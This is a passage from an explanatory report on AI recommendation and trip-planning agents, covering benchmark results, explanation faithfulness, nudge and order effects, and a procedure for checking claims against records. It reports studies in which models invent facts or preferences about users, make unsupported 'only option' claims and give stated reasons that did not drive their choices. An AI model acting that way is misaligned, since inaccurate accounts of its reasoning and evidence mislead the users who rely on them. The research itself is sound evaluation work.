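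The models failed mainly at planning, at least when they had the information as text. For the 30 trips with the most fixed appointments, the researchers put all the necessary times in the prompt so that the models did not have to search for them, but GPT-5.2's success rate stayed at 36.67%. Screenshots of web pages made the task harder because the models also had to tell available slots from sold-out ones. With screenshots, GPT-5.2's success rate on all 150 trips was 19.33%.

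The average success rate across models fell from 36.3% for trips with six or seven time constraints to 18.3% with eight or nine and 3.4% with ten or eleven. If each constraint added the same independent risk of failure, a rate of 36.3% in the first group would fall to about 27% in the second and 19% in the third. The actual drop is much steeper, possibly because each appointment restricts the times available for the others.

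*WorldTravel* describes this drop as a limit at about ten constraints, but the limit differs between models. GPT-5.2 still succeeded on 13.5% of trips with ten or eleven constraints, while GLM-4.6 succeeded on none. The number of fixed appointments doesn't explain the drop by itself, because GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the 30 trips with the most appointments than on the full set.

### An acceptable trip and the best trip

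A traveler who asks for the cheapest trip may get a feasible plan that costs far more than necessary. In *COMPASS*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using 281 requests for trips to US national parks. Some requests involved only a hotel, while others added flights and a hiking permit or guided tour. The database contained more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers from Booking.com.

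The agent talked with a simulated user, played by GPT-5, who revealed some constraints only during the conversation. The user also said what to optimize, such as the total price or the number of items met on a wish list. A program checked every combination of offers, discarded those that broke a constraint and ranked the rest, so the researchers could see where the agent's final recommendation stood among the acceptable ones.

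Leading models recommended an acceptable trip in 70% to 90% of cases, but recommended one in the top 5% or 10% of acceptable trips in only about 20% to 60%. Averaged over five runs, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended a top-5% trip in 33.7% of tasks and a top-20% trip in 52.6%.

The rate of acceptable trips is much higher in COMPASS than in TREK and *WorldTravel*, but COMPASS requests can usually be met in far more ways. One request for a trip from New York to Yosemite had 1,800 combinations of flight and hotel that met every constraint, and another request had 19,589 acceptable trips. Some of the simulated users also pointed out broken constraints, which gave the agent a chance to correct them.

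Qin and colleagues found that agents missed the best trips mainly because they searched too little. Technical mistakes with the search tools were too rare to explain the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 made errors in 0.3% of its tool calls and GPT-5 in 1.45%. Agents that retrieved more offers were more likely to find a near-best trip. In one case, the user wanted the cheapest five-day trip to Yellowstone at any time in August. GPT-5 compared flights in early, middle and late August and avoided weekends, when prices tended to be higher. Claude Sonnet 4 checked only two dates, gave no reason for choosing them and then booked a hotel for dates that didn't match the flights.

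More searching helps only if the model can handle the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 different tool calls, and when it did, its success rate fell, possibly because harder requests needed more searches. But when it could write programs to run the searches, it often made that many calls and still succeeded. The share of its recommendations in the top 10% rose from 57% to 66%.

Asking the agent to double-check its answer didn't measurably improve the results. GPT-5 reached the top 5% with 52.4% of the suspicious users, who asked for this check, and with 55.6% of the trusting users. An agent that only reviews the offers it has already found can't find a cheaper one.

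## Reasons that the records contradict or do not support

An agent that has searched only two dates may recommend a trip that meets every constraint and call it "the cheapest in August". The search results don't support that reason. How much of the records someone must read to check a reason depends on the kind of claim it makes.

### Five kinds of claim

A reason for recommending Elm at 10:00 could include any of these claims:

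| Kind | Example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | "Elm has video" | The video entry in Elm's row |
| Comparison | "Elm is smaller than Fir" | The seat counts of both rooms |
| Uniqueness | "Elm is the only suitable room at 10:00" | Every row and every booking |
| Absence | "Nothing else is free" | Every other room's bookings |
| Claim about the user | "You prefer small rooms" | The request or a saved preference |

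A single sentence often combines several kinds of claim. "Elm has the video you always need and is smaller than Fir" contains a claim about Elm's attributes, a claim about the user's needs and a comparison with Fir, and any of the three could be false while the others are true.

An agent can confirm an attribute from a single cell, but only if the records contain that cell. In the failed *Shopping Companion* runs, agents asserted features such as "ultrasonic" and "pet-safe" without confirming them. *Sentry* includes a lesson against inferring size, color, material or compatibility from a title. If the product page doesn't give an attribute, the agent should look for it among the visible options or choose another product.

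A comparison is valid only if both values measure the same thing. If one hotel's record gives the price per night before tax and another's gives the total for the stay, a model can copy both prices correctly and still wrongly claim that one hotel is cheaper.

### Why "the only one" needs the whole table

Claims of uniqueness or absence are claims about every other option. Confirming that Elm is the only suitable room at 10:00 requires a reason to exclude each of the other three. Cedar has too few seats, Delta is on the wrong floor and Fir is booked until 11:00, so the claim is true, but nobody could confirm it without Fir's row.

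To confirm that Elm is the only suitable room in an office with 40 rooms, an agent must rule out the other 39, but it can refute the claim by finding one other suitable room. An agent whose search returned only ten rooms may therefore be able to refute the claim but can't confirm it. If the other nine are unsuitable, it could truthfully write "the only suitable room among the ten I found".

Small changes in wording also decide whether an absence claim is true:

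| Claim made when recommending Elm at 10:00 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "No other suitable room is free at 10:00" | True |
| "No other room is free at 10:00" | False, because Delta is free all morning |
| "No other suitable room is free before noon" | False, because Fir is free from 11:00 |

"Nothing else is free" could mean any of the three. A user would probably take it to mean that there is no alternative that morning. If one of the seven people can't arrive until 10:45, Fir at 11:00 is clearly better than Elm at 10:00, but a user who believes the claim will either start without that person or postpone the meeting.

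A false absence claim is also hard to discover afterwards. If a model wrongly says that no other room is free, the group meets in Elm and never learns that Fir was free too. They would notice a false claim that a room has video when they arrived and found no screen.

### Claims about the user

The room table has no information about the user, so it can't be used to confirm "You prefer small rooms". Evidence for that has to come from the request, an earlier conversation or a saved profile. In *Shopping Companion*, the agents that made up preferences had searched the user's saved preferences, but relied on short fragments of the results instead of opening the full entry.

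A preference the user did express may also be out of date. *CARTBench* tests for this with 169 cases based on real shopping requests, each with a dated conversation and a set of product records. In one case, the deadline for a gift has already passed. In another, a traveler hasn't chosen a destination, so the power requirements are unknown.

One group of criteria checks whether the answer leaves such unknowns open. The seven commercial models met between 87.5% and 96.2% of these criteria, and GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest. Three open-weight Qwen3.5 models met between 65.7% and 78.6%. All ten had instructions to follow current needs, leave unknowns open and support their claims, so they might do worse with an ordinary prompt.

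### Where product advice goes wrong

Hallak and colleagues sort the 19 failures in their framework into six groups, which follow the path from the request to the final choice:

| Step | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | 3 | The answer adds a fact that the user never stated |
| Attributing beliefs | 3 | It presents the model's own assumption as the user's |
| Forming constraints and preferences | 5 | "SUV or minivan" becomes "SUV only" |
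| Listing candidates | 3 | The list includes a car that is no longer available |
| Filtering | 2 | A five-seat car stays on a list for a family of six |
| Ranking | 3 | The final choice contradicts the explanation |

They also list the evidence that a reviewer would need to establish each failure. A reviewer can show that an answer invented a fact about the user by comparing the answer with the request. A reviewer can identify a contradiction between the choice and the explanation from the answer alone, for example when the explanation treats low running costs as decisive but says that the recommended car costs more to run.

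Listing options and choosing among them can fail separately. Llama-70B listed up to 40 laptops for each request, and for 95.5% of requests the list included at least one that online commenters had suggested. When such a laptop was available, the model chose one only 47.0% of the time. The commenters' suggestions were not always good, so choosing a different laptop was not necessarily a mistake.

The study confirmed few errors in the choice of product. It found 34 car recommendations that conflicted with a stated requirement, and Mistral-14B made 17 of them, out of 447 answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 made none, although most of their answers could not be assessed. In a similar check of whether headphones had the requested wired or wireless connection, the evidence supported 795 of 924 answers, contradicted none and was inconclusive for the other 129.

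The study's figures for invented facts about the user look much worse, but they come from an unreliable automatic check. It flagged between 59 and 99 of every 100 answers, depending on the model. The check flags any claim about the user that contains a number missing from the request, or that has fewer than half of its main words in common with the request, so even a harmless paraphrase can be flagged. A reviewer read 140 answers from the seven models and gave a clear verdict on 123. The check had flagged 101 of these, but the reviewer agreed with only 24 of the flags and found 2 problems that the check had missed. By this count, about a fifth of the 123 answers invented something about the user. However, the sample covered only 20 requests, and nobody independently validated the reviewer's labels.

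Hallak and colleagues also tested whether models would still prefer the cars they had recommended. They showed each of six models its own recommendation next to a car that an online commenter had mentioned, without saying where either came from. The models preferred the commenter's car in both presentation orders in 1.9% to 6.5% of cases, depending on the model. In a repeat of the test with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, some of the reasons given for this preference introduced priorities that the user had never stated or made questionable claims about the cars. A model's preference for the commenter's car therefore doesn't establish that its original recommendation was worse.

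### Comparing explanations with reviews

An explanation can contain both true and false statements, so researchers often split it into individual statements before grading it. Kabongo and Guigue (2025) did this in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* for six systems that explain why a user would like or dislike a product. They compared each explanation with the user's review, using data from five Amazon product categories.

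A language model, Llama-3-8B, first extracts the relevant statements from each review. Each statement covers one aspect of the product and has a topic and a label of positive, negative or neutral. From a review of a sweater bought as a gift, the model extracts that the sweater has a cute design (positive), that the material feels cheap (negative) and that it runs true to size (neutral). The method leaves out that the sweater was a gift and the reviewer's history with the brand, because these don't explain the reviewer's opinion of it. A set of rules then combines the statements into a reference explanation.

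*Precision* measures how much of the generated explanation the reference supports, and *recall* measures how much of the reference the generated explanation covers:

```
precision = 1/n × Σ f(generated statement, reference explanation)
recall    = 1/m × Σ f(reference statement, generated explanation)
```

The generated explanation has n statements and the reference has m. Another language model computes f, a score for how well a text supports a statement. Suppose a system writes that the sweater has a cute design, runs true to size, feels luxurious and is machine-washable. If f is 1 for a supported statement and 0 otherwise, precision is 2/4, or 50%, because the review supports only the first two statements. Recall is 2/3, or 67%, because the explanation omits one of the reference's three statements, that the material is cheap.

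Average precision ranged from 4.38% to 32.88% across the systems and product categories, and recall from 0.27% to 29.86%. But the same explanations scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity is a poor test of truth because contradictory statements, such as "the material feels cheap" and "the material feels luxurious", can have the same topic and nearly the same words.

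The remaining statements could still be true despite the low precision. A sweater may well be machine-washable even if the reviewer didn't mention it. A checker would need the product's record as well as the review to tell an unsupported claim from a contradicted one.

Kabongo and Guigue also used a model that estimates whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. For each generated statement, they took the best match in the review and subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability that the statement followed. The average for XRec, the newest of the six systems, was negative in four of the five categories, which means that contradiction was on average more probable than support, even with the best match.

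The grading method also affected which system scored best. XRec had the highest precision in four categories when a language model compared each statement with the whole reference, but the lowest in four categories when the score was the probability that the statement followed from a single review statement.

All six systems are old or small by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to the error rates of today's assistants. NRT and Att2Seq use recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind current language models. PETER, CER and PEPLER use transformers, and PEPLER is based on GPT-2. XRec uses Llama-2-7B, from 2023.

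### Good ratings for inaccurate explanations

In Mehta (2026), in *HELM*, 12 specialists in film, books and food rated recommendations across 847 scenarios. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for overall quality, which included a rating for what Mehta calls faithfulness. This rating covers both invented facts and whether the explanation reflects the real basis for the recommendation. A program separately compared the claims about each item with its record:

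| System | Explanation quality | Rated faithfulness | Automated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.21 | 4.02 | 81.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 3.72 | 3.58 | 76.2% |
| P5 | 3.51 | 3.45 | 84.3% |
| Fixed templates | 2.87 | 3.78 | 97.1% |

The specialists rated GPT-4 highest for faithfulness, although its accuracy was 15 percentage points below that of the templates, which fill in standard sentences. They rated P5, an older model trained for recommendation, lowest, although its claims were more accurate than GPT-4's. The ratings and the program's accuracy scores measured slightly different things, but the ratings did not correspond to factual accuracy.

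Mehta writes that 18.3% of GPT-4's explanations contained factual errors, but the formula in the appendix divides verified claims by all claims. If 18.3% is the share of claims that could not be verified, the share of explanations with at least one such claim would be higher, about 55% if each explanation made four claims and errors were independent. Some of these claims may not be false, because the total may include claims that the records could not settle, such as subjective ones.

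According to the specialists, GPT-4 also rarely expressed uncertainty and sounded equally confident whether its evidence was strong or weak. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may make far fewer errors.

### Whether false reasons persuade people

In *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Maes, Michiels and Smets warn that plausible but inaccurate justifications could mislead users at scale. Experiments show that people often like false explanations and fail to notice errors, but there is weaker evidence that such explanations change people's choices.

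In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 18 versions of the explanations for film recommendations. The baseline prompt included the connection the recommender had actually used, such as a genre shared by the recommended film and one the user had watched. Other prompts contained nothing about the user's tastes or the recommender, and with those the model made up which films the user had watched or which genres the user liked.

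The researchers tested five versions on 216 people, who rated explanations on six questions, including whether they were satisfied and whether they wanted to watch the film. The factual baseline had the lowest average, 3.12 out of 5. The highest average, 3.63, was for a version in which the researchers described the user only as a layperson and asked for transparency in the prompt. Fourteen language models rated the same two versions 2.61 and 3.55.

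People may have preferred the detail and either not noticed or not minded that it was invented. The baseline explanations were about one sentence long, and longer explanations generally received higher ratings. Participants also judged recommendations made for someone else, so they often couldn't tell whether a claim such as "you enjoy thrillers" was true. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest that people may notice false claims more easily in explanations of their own recommendations. They would be less likely to notice a false claim such as "nothing else is free", because they know their own tastes but not what is in the booking table.

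The explanations also affected how the language models judged the films. For the same recommendations, DeepSeek's average rating of recommendation quality ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 across the 18 versions, and Claude's from 1.74 to 2.55. An LLM judge that grades a recommendation together with its explanation may therefore give a higher grade because the explanation is persuasive, even if it is false.

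Arguments can also make a wrong answer seem more plausible. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to 100 common-sense questions on a five-point scale. When GPT-4o argued for a wrong answer, the answer's average rating rose by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

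The effect nearly disappeared when people saw arguments both for and against the answer. Ratings of wrong answers then rose by 0.05 points on one set and fell by 0.17 on the other. Recommendations might mislead less if they also gave the case against an option, though Palta and colleagues did not test recommendations.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people notice errors in answers about everyday decisions, such as choosing a hotel or buying a car. In a pilot, 21 people each reviewed one correct answer, one that broke a constraint and one with a factual error that contradicted a supporting source. Six people identified the broken constraint, but only one identified the factual error. This was too few to study factual errors further, so the main experiment used only broken constraints.

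In that experiment, half of the 180 participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They felt better understood than the other half, spent less time reviewing the advice and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a constraint. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that one of the questions had covered. The advice followed the preferences they had just given, which may have made them less likely to check the rest.

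Other experiments measured whether explanations change decisions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and then chose again. Text explanations seemed to persuade people without AI experience the most, regardless of whether the suggestion was correct. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew participants' attention, and several participants said the explanations increased their trust. However, the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the AI's recommendations or how confident they were in their decisions. Three participants missed the explanations, and two found them too text-heavy to engage with fully, which may have weakened any effect.

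## Stated reasons that did not drive the choice

Every claim in a reason can be true even if the reason had nothing to do with the model's choice. Suppose the group of seven moves its one-hour meeting to 14:00, when both Elm and Fir are free, and the model replies, "Elm, because its 8 seats suit your group better than Fir's 12." The seat counts are right and the argument is sensible, but the model may have chosen Elm because it comes before Fir in the table.

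*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. The model can still write a convincing explanation, because almost any suitable option has some true advantage to cite.

### Two tests on Elm and Fir

One way to test a stated reason is to change the data it cites. If we swap the two seat counts, Elm has 12 seats and Fir has 8, and both rooms are still large enough. A model that chose Elm for its 8 seats should now recommend Fir. If it still recommends Elm, perhaps "because its 12 seats leave plenty of space", the seat count probably didn't determine its choice.

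The other test changes something the reason leaves out. Moving Fir's row above Elm's changes nothing about either room, so the model should still recommend Elm. If it switches to Fir, the order of the rows affected its choice. The same test works for a badge, such as the words "most popular room" in Fir's record.

The two possible causes lead to different predictions:

| Version of the table | If seats decide | If row order decides |
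|---|---|---|
| Original | Elm | Elm |
| Seat counts swapped | Fir | Elm |
| Rows swapped | Elm | Fir |
| Both swapped | Fir | Fir |

Only the two middle versions distinguish the causes, so it's important to make one change at a time. Both causes can also affect the choice together. If the model recommends Elm in 95 of 100 runs with the original table, 40 after the seat swap and 85 after the row swap, the seat count had a large influence and the row order a small one. The stated reason would then be mostly faithful but incomplete.

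Order affects some models more than others. In the car comparisons by Hallak and colleagues, five of the six models stuck to their own recommendation in both orders in 78.5% to 85.8% of trials, but Llama-8B did so in only 59.1%.

### Supplying the missing fact

Rastogi used the first kind of test on reasons for rejecting a candidate. A small open-weight model chose among several short profiles and said what a rejected one lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence containing the missing fact and asked again.

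In one case, Llama-3.1-8B ruled out the 1921 film *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. The sentence was not true of the film, but the test only required the profile to include the missing kind of fact.

Adding any sentence might change the choice, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same profile. Rastogi then added both sentences to the profile of a third candidate that the model had not mentioned. When asked the unchanged question again, the models repeated their original choice in all 1,264 cases.

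In the part of the experiment with three models and four candidates, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7 cases. The difference is small, at just under 5 percentage points over about 380 cases, but it remained statistically significant after a correction for the study's twelve comparisons. The small difference doesn't make the other reasons false, since a candidate can have several weaknesses and the model may have named only one.

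The effect was less certain with three other models, where the counts of 10 and 6 were too small to confirm it or rule it out. With six candidates, the counts were 32 and 15, a difference that was not significant after the correction.

The clearest result was an effect of irrelevant sentences, unrelated to the stated reasons. With six candidates, an irrelevant sentence drew the choice to the rejected candidate but not to the unmentioned one in 36 cases, and to the unmentioned candidate but not to the rejected one in 9. The rejected candidate may often be the runner-up, so a small disturbance could be enough to make it win. Before any edit, the models gave it an average probability of 14%, compared with 6% for the unmentioned candidate. Rastogi could neither confirm nor exclude the runner-up explanation.

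A test on rooms therefore needs a similar control. If a model rejects Fir for lacking a whiteboard and then chooses it once the record says "has a whiteboard", the tester should also try adding "has a blue carpet" instead. If the carpet changes the model's choice just as often, the whiteboard was probably not the reason.

Even with this control, the result is hard to interpret. The sentences with the missing fact read more naturally than the irrelevant ones, and the effect was weaker and no longer significant in the third of cases where the two were closest in naturalness. The program that extracted the models' choices also needed correcting, because it had recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the answers Rastogi could check. Rastogi concludes that we still don't know whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

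In the pilot, models gave a reason of this kind in 20.8% of cases without prompting and in 72.5% when Rastogi asked for one, while their accuracy stayed at about 68%. The models may therefore have given many of these reasons only because they were asked.

### What moves a shopping agent

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured what influences agents when they shop. Agents based on 17 models opened the pages of two similar products in a simulated online store and put the better one in the cart. The researchers varied which product came first and added short messages, or nudges, such as "This product is a best seller!" They also made the products' ratings equal in some trials, and both ratings and prices equal in others. They ran more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people chose between the original pairs.

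The table shows how much each feature changed a product's chance of being chosen, in percentage points. The last column is for products with equal prices and ratings:

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 | +55.8 |
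| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano chose almost entirely by order, so any reason it gave about price or quality would probably have been unfaithful. Order also affected stronger models when there were few other differences between the options. With equal prices and ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 47.4 percentage points less likely to choose the product it had viewed first. Newer models have replaced all of these and may have different sensitivities.

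The researchers also used GPT-4o to record which factors the agents mentioned in their written reasoning and notes. The mentions matched the measured effects well, which suggests that the written reasoning was at least partly faithful. But the categories were price, rating, nudge and "other", so the analysis couldn't show whether agents acknowledged the effect of order. The agents also had instructions to write down useful information about each product, so they might have noted prices and ratings that didn't affect the choice. Cherep and colleagues consider the experiments more reliable evidence than the written reasoning.

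In another experiment, the agents received a sentence about the user. When it said the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the nudges lost nearly all their effect, and when it said the user was on a tight budget, price influenced their choices much more. A reason that cites a preference the user stated is therefore more likely to have driven the choice than one the model came up with by itself.

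### The price of a badge

A badge can strongly influence a model's choice or only break ties. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the strength of this influence in money. They showed models two products with matching specifications and ratings, added a sales message to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The audit covered headphones and coffee machines, with 113,472 trials on seven models.

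When GPT-4o was choosing headphones, calling a product a best seller chosen by over 10,000 customers offset a 12.9% higher price. "Recommended by audio experts" offset 19.8%. A product described as "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of choices at equal prices, but the sentence offset only a 1.6% higher price, so it mattered mainly when prices were nearly equal. The audit did not test hotels, but if the 12.9% figure held for them, a best-seller badge could lead an assistant to recommend a $225 room over an otherwise identical one at $200.

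In another comparison, one product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. These statements contain the same information, but the first offset a 22.3% higher price for GPT-4o and a 7.6% higher price for Claude Sonnet. Llama-3.3-70B showed no such effect. The explanation "I chose it because 9 out of 10 buyers keep it" would be grounded in the data, but it would give the user no reason to prefer that product.

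The models could answer only "Left" or "Right", so the audit doesn't show whether they would have mentioned the sales messages in their reasons. It does show how alternating the order can hide a preference for the first option. If a model always picks the first option, each product wins half the time and the model appears indifferent. Llama-3.1-8B picked the first option in about 97% of trials, which an analyst would notice only by looking at the two orders separately.

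### Comparing reasons with influence

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, compares the reasons models give with the attributes that influence their choices. It uses keywords to count how often 35,223 stated reasons mention each hotel attribute, and estimates each attribute's share of the total influence from the choices.

The two rankings of attributes were broadly similar for every model, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings. However, a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the influence on the choice, but at most 0.7% of reasons mentioned it. The reasons also rarely mentioned the number of reviews, which accounted for 9.4%. Brand accounted for only 2.0%, yet one model mentioned it in up to 55% of its reasons.

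These are averages, and a factor that rarely matters can still decide a particular case. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes a way to estimate the main factor behind a single choice between two options, A and B. Each option has a low, medium or high level of four attributes, coded as −1, 0 and 1. A statistical model learns from many choices how much weight each attribute carries, and then calculates its contribution to a new choice:

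```
contribution = weight × (level of A − level of B)
```

The attribute that most strongly supports the predicted choice counts as its driver. In an invented example, Elm is high on quietness and Fir is low, a difference of 2. Elm is medium on closeness and Fir is low, a difference of 1. With weights of 0.4 for quietness and 1.5 for closeness, quietness contributes 0.8 and closeness 1.5. A model that recommended Elm "because it is quieter" would cite a true advantage that counted in Elm's favor, but closeness counted almost twice as much.

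This method needs many earlier choices from the same language model under similar conditions. As noted in the paper, the result is also an inference from the model's behavior rather than a direct observation of how it decided.

### Better reasons from worse rankings

A reason can also cite facts that are useful to know, whether or not the model used them. Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) studied this with grocery shopping in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*. They gave language models 28 facts about a customer's history with a product, such as how often the customer had bought it and the number of days since the last purchase. The models rated how likely the customer was to buy it again, cited exactly three of the facts and wrote an explanation.

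To test the cited facts, the researchers used two conventional ranking programs trained on past purchases. They replaced the three facts with typical values and measured how much worse the programs became at predicting the next order:

```
loss = ranking quality with all facts − ranking quality with cited facts masked
```

A large loss means the facts help predict what customers buy. It doesn't show that the language model relied on them, because the masking affects only the conventional programs.

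The researchers also gave GPT-4o a second prompt, which added how each value compared with those of other products and used more neutral instructions. On a private grocery dataset, this prompt made GPT-4o's own rankings worse, lowering a common quality score from 0.624 to 0.560, but the facts it cited were more useful. Masking them lowered the score of one of the conventional programs by 0.081, compared with 0.024 under the first prompt, and the facts did better on all 18 measures of this loss. A company that compared only the rankings would have missed this improvement.

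The improvement did not carry over reliably to two public datasets, where only 7 of the 18 measures improved on one and 8 on the other. On one of these datasets, masking the facts that GPT-4o had cited under the original prompt made one of the programs slightly better on most measures. With only 100 customers per dataset, small differences may be due to chance.

GPT-4o's explanations almost always quoted their evidence correctly. Across 3,599 explanations, agreement between the numbers in the text and the data scored 0.996 out of 1. A check of those numbers alone would therefore have passed nearly every explanation, including those that cited facts of little use for predicting the next order.

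### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

Researchers disagree about how much these experiments show. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests which change the input are poorly suited to checking language models' explanations of their own answers. A model can answer the same question differently on another run, and a change as small as a missing comma can alter its answer. It may also ignore the edited text and answer from what it learned in training, or its answer may change because the edit looks unnatural. Asking for an explanation can also affect the decision.

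Some of these problems can be solved. Repeating each version many times shows how much the choice varies when the input stays the same, and irrelevant edits show how sensitive it is to small changes. Asking for a reason in every version keeps the effect of asking constant. Swapping two seat counts leaves the table looking natural, unlike deleting words from a sentence.

Models' reliance on memory is a bigger problem in tests on famous hotels than in tests on meeting rooms. But if a model keeps citing a hotel's pool after the record lists it as closed, the stated reason doesn't describe how the model used the record. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged choice can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. Their objections are strongest against tests that use a single run or have no control.

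Another difficulty would remain even with a perfectly stable model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, *sufficiency*, keeps only the facts that the explanation cites and checks whether they still support the choice. Another, *comprehensiveness*, removes those facts and checks whether support for the choice falls:

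```
sufficiency       = support with all facts − support with cited facts only
comprehensiveness = support with all facts − support without cited facts
```

A faithful explanation should have a low value on the first and a high value on the second. Suppose Elm's record lists a screen, a projector and a location near the lift, and the model's probability of choosing Elm over Fir depends on which of these facts it sees:

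| Facts in Elm's record | Probability of choosing Elm |
|---|---|
| Screen, projector, near the lift | 0.9 |
| Projector, near the lift | 0.9 |
| Screen, projector | 0.6 |
| Screen only | 0.6 |
| Near the lift only | 0.5 |

"Because it has a screen" has a sufficiency of 0.3, and "because it is near the lift" has 0.4. Lower is better, so the screen is the better explanation by this measure. The location is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability by 0.3. Removing the screen has no effect, since the projector does the same job.

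Neither result is a measurement error. "Because it has a screen" could mean either that a screen is enough to make Elm attractive or that Elm would lose its appeal without one. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" has a definite meaning only after someone has decided what the explanation claims, and that this decision should depend on how the explanation will be used.

They illustrate this with a refused loan. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method splits the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a letter with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use was a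 mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

### What a booking service needs from a reason

Most people who book a room need facts that help them accept or overrule the recommendation, not an account of how the model reached its choice. "Elm has 8 seats, Fir has 12, and both are free at 14:00" gives them those facts, even if the model simply took the first suitable row. The service can check each fact against the table without settling the dispute over faithfulness, as long as it doesn't present them as the model's reasons for choosing Elm. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate.

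A claim about why the model chose Elm needs more support. The service should first define the claim precisely, for example that the model would have recommended Fir if the seat counts had been swapped. It can then test the claim on a sample of requests, using repeated runs and irrelevant edits for comparison. The service should test the effects of list order and badges separately, even if the stated reasons don't mention them, because a user who sees only the recommendation can't discover those effects.

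The difference matters most to people who might act on the stated reason. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. If an assistant keeps saying that it passed over a hotel for lacking a gym, the owner might build one. This could be an expensive mistake if the hotel's place in the list actually decided the choice.

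## Checking a recommendation against the records

A *checker*, a program or model that compares a recommendation with the records, can verify most of what the recommendation states using only the request, the records and the finished answer. It has to check one small claim at a time, because the records can confirm or refute "Elm has 8 seats" but not "Elm is ideal for your team".

### The procedure

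1. Split the answer into single claims, including implied ones. Recommending "Elm at 11:00" implies that Elm exists and is free for the whole meeting.
2. Match each option that the answer names to one record.
3. Turn each claim into a query, a precise request to the database.
4. Compare the result with the claim, within a set tolerance for numbers.
5. Label the claim confirmed, contradicted or not in the records.
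6. Recompute every hard constraint in the request, even if the answer doesn't mention it.

Dropping a small word when splitting an answer into claims can change whether a claim is true. If several floor-2 rooms have video, for example, it is false to call one of them "the only floor-2 room with video", but the claim becomes true if "only" is dropped. *SciLens* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, separates statements that a table can settle from background such as motives and interpretations. Its instructions call for strict treatment of exact numbers, rankings and words that limit a claim's scope.

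Matching a claim to a record can fail even when the names are identical. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a mining company reused 55.82% of its operational water. The company's table has rows for reused water and total use under "All Operations", and rows with the same names under "Mining Operations". The first pair gives 55.82% and confirms the claim, while the second gives about 75% and would contradict it. Ravikumar's tests of matching methods showed the opposite problem with product titles, where one item can have several names.

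For the query, a prompt in *CRAFT* (2026) asks a language model for the shortest one that is sufficient to verify a statement. To test whether Elm is the only floor-2 room with video, the checker can search for another such room:

```
SELECT room FROM rooms
WHERE floor = 2 AND video = 'yes' AND room <> 'Elm'
```

The last condition excludes Elm itself. If the query returns any room, the claim is false.

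The tolerance should depend on the claim. "About $200" is a fair description of a $204 room, but "under $200" is not. A booking that overlaps the meeting by one minute is still a clash.

The third label keeps the checker from guessing when the required data are missing. Saha and colleagues' system returns "not enough info" in that case, and *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) allows the equivalent label only after the model has examined the data. A query that fails because of a misspelled column name doesn't show that the information is missing.

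### The bad answer, claim by claim

The bad answer to the room request was "Elm at 11:00; it has a whiteboard and is the only floor-2 room with video." The procedure gives these verdicts:

| Claim | Result of the query | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A room called Elm exists | One matching record | Confirmed |
| Elm is free from 11:00 to 12:00 | A booking from 11:30 to 12:30 | Contradicted |
| Elm has a whiteboard | No whiteboard column | Not in the records |
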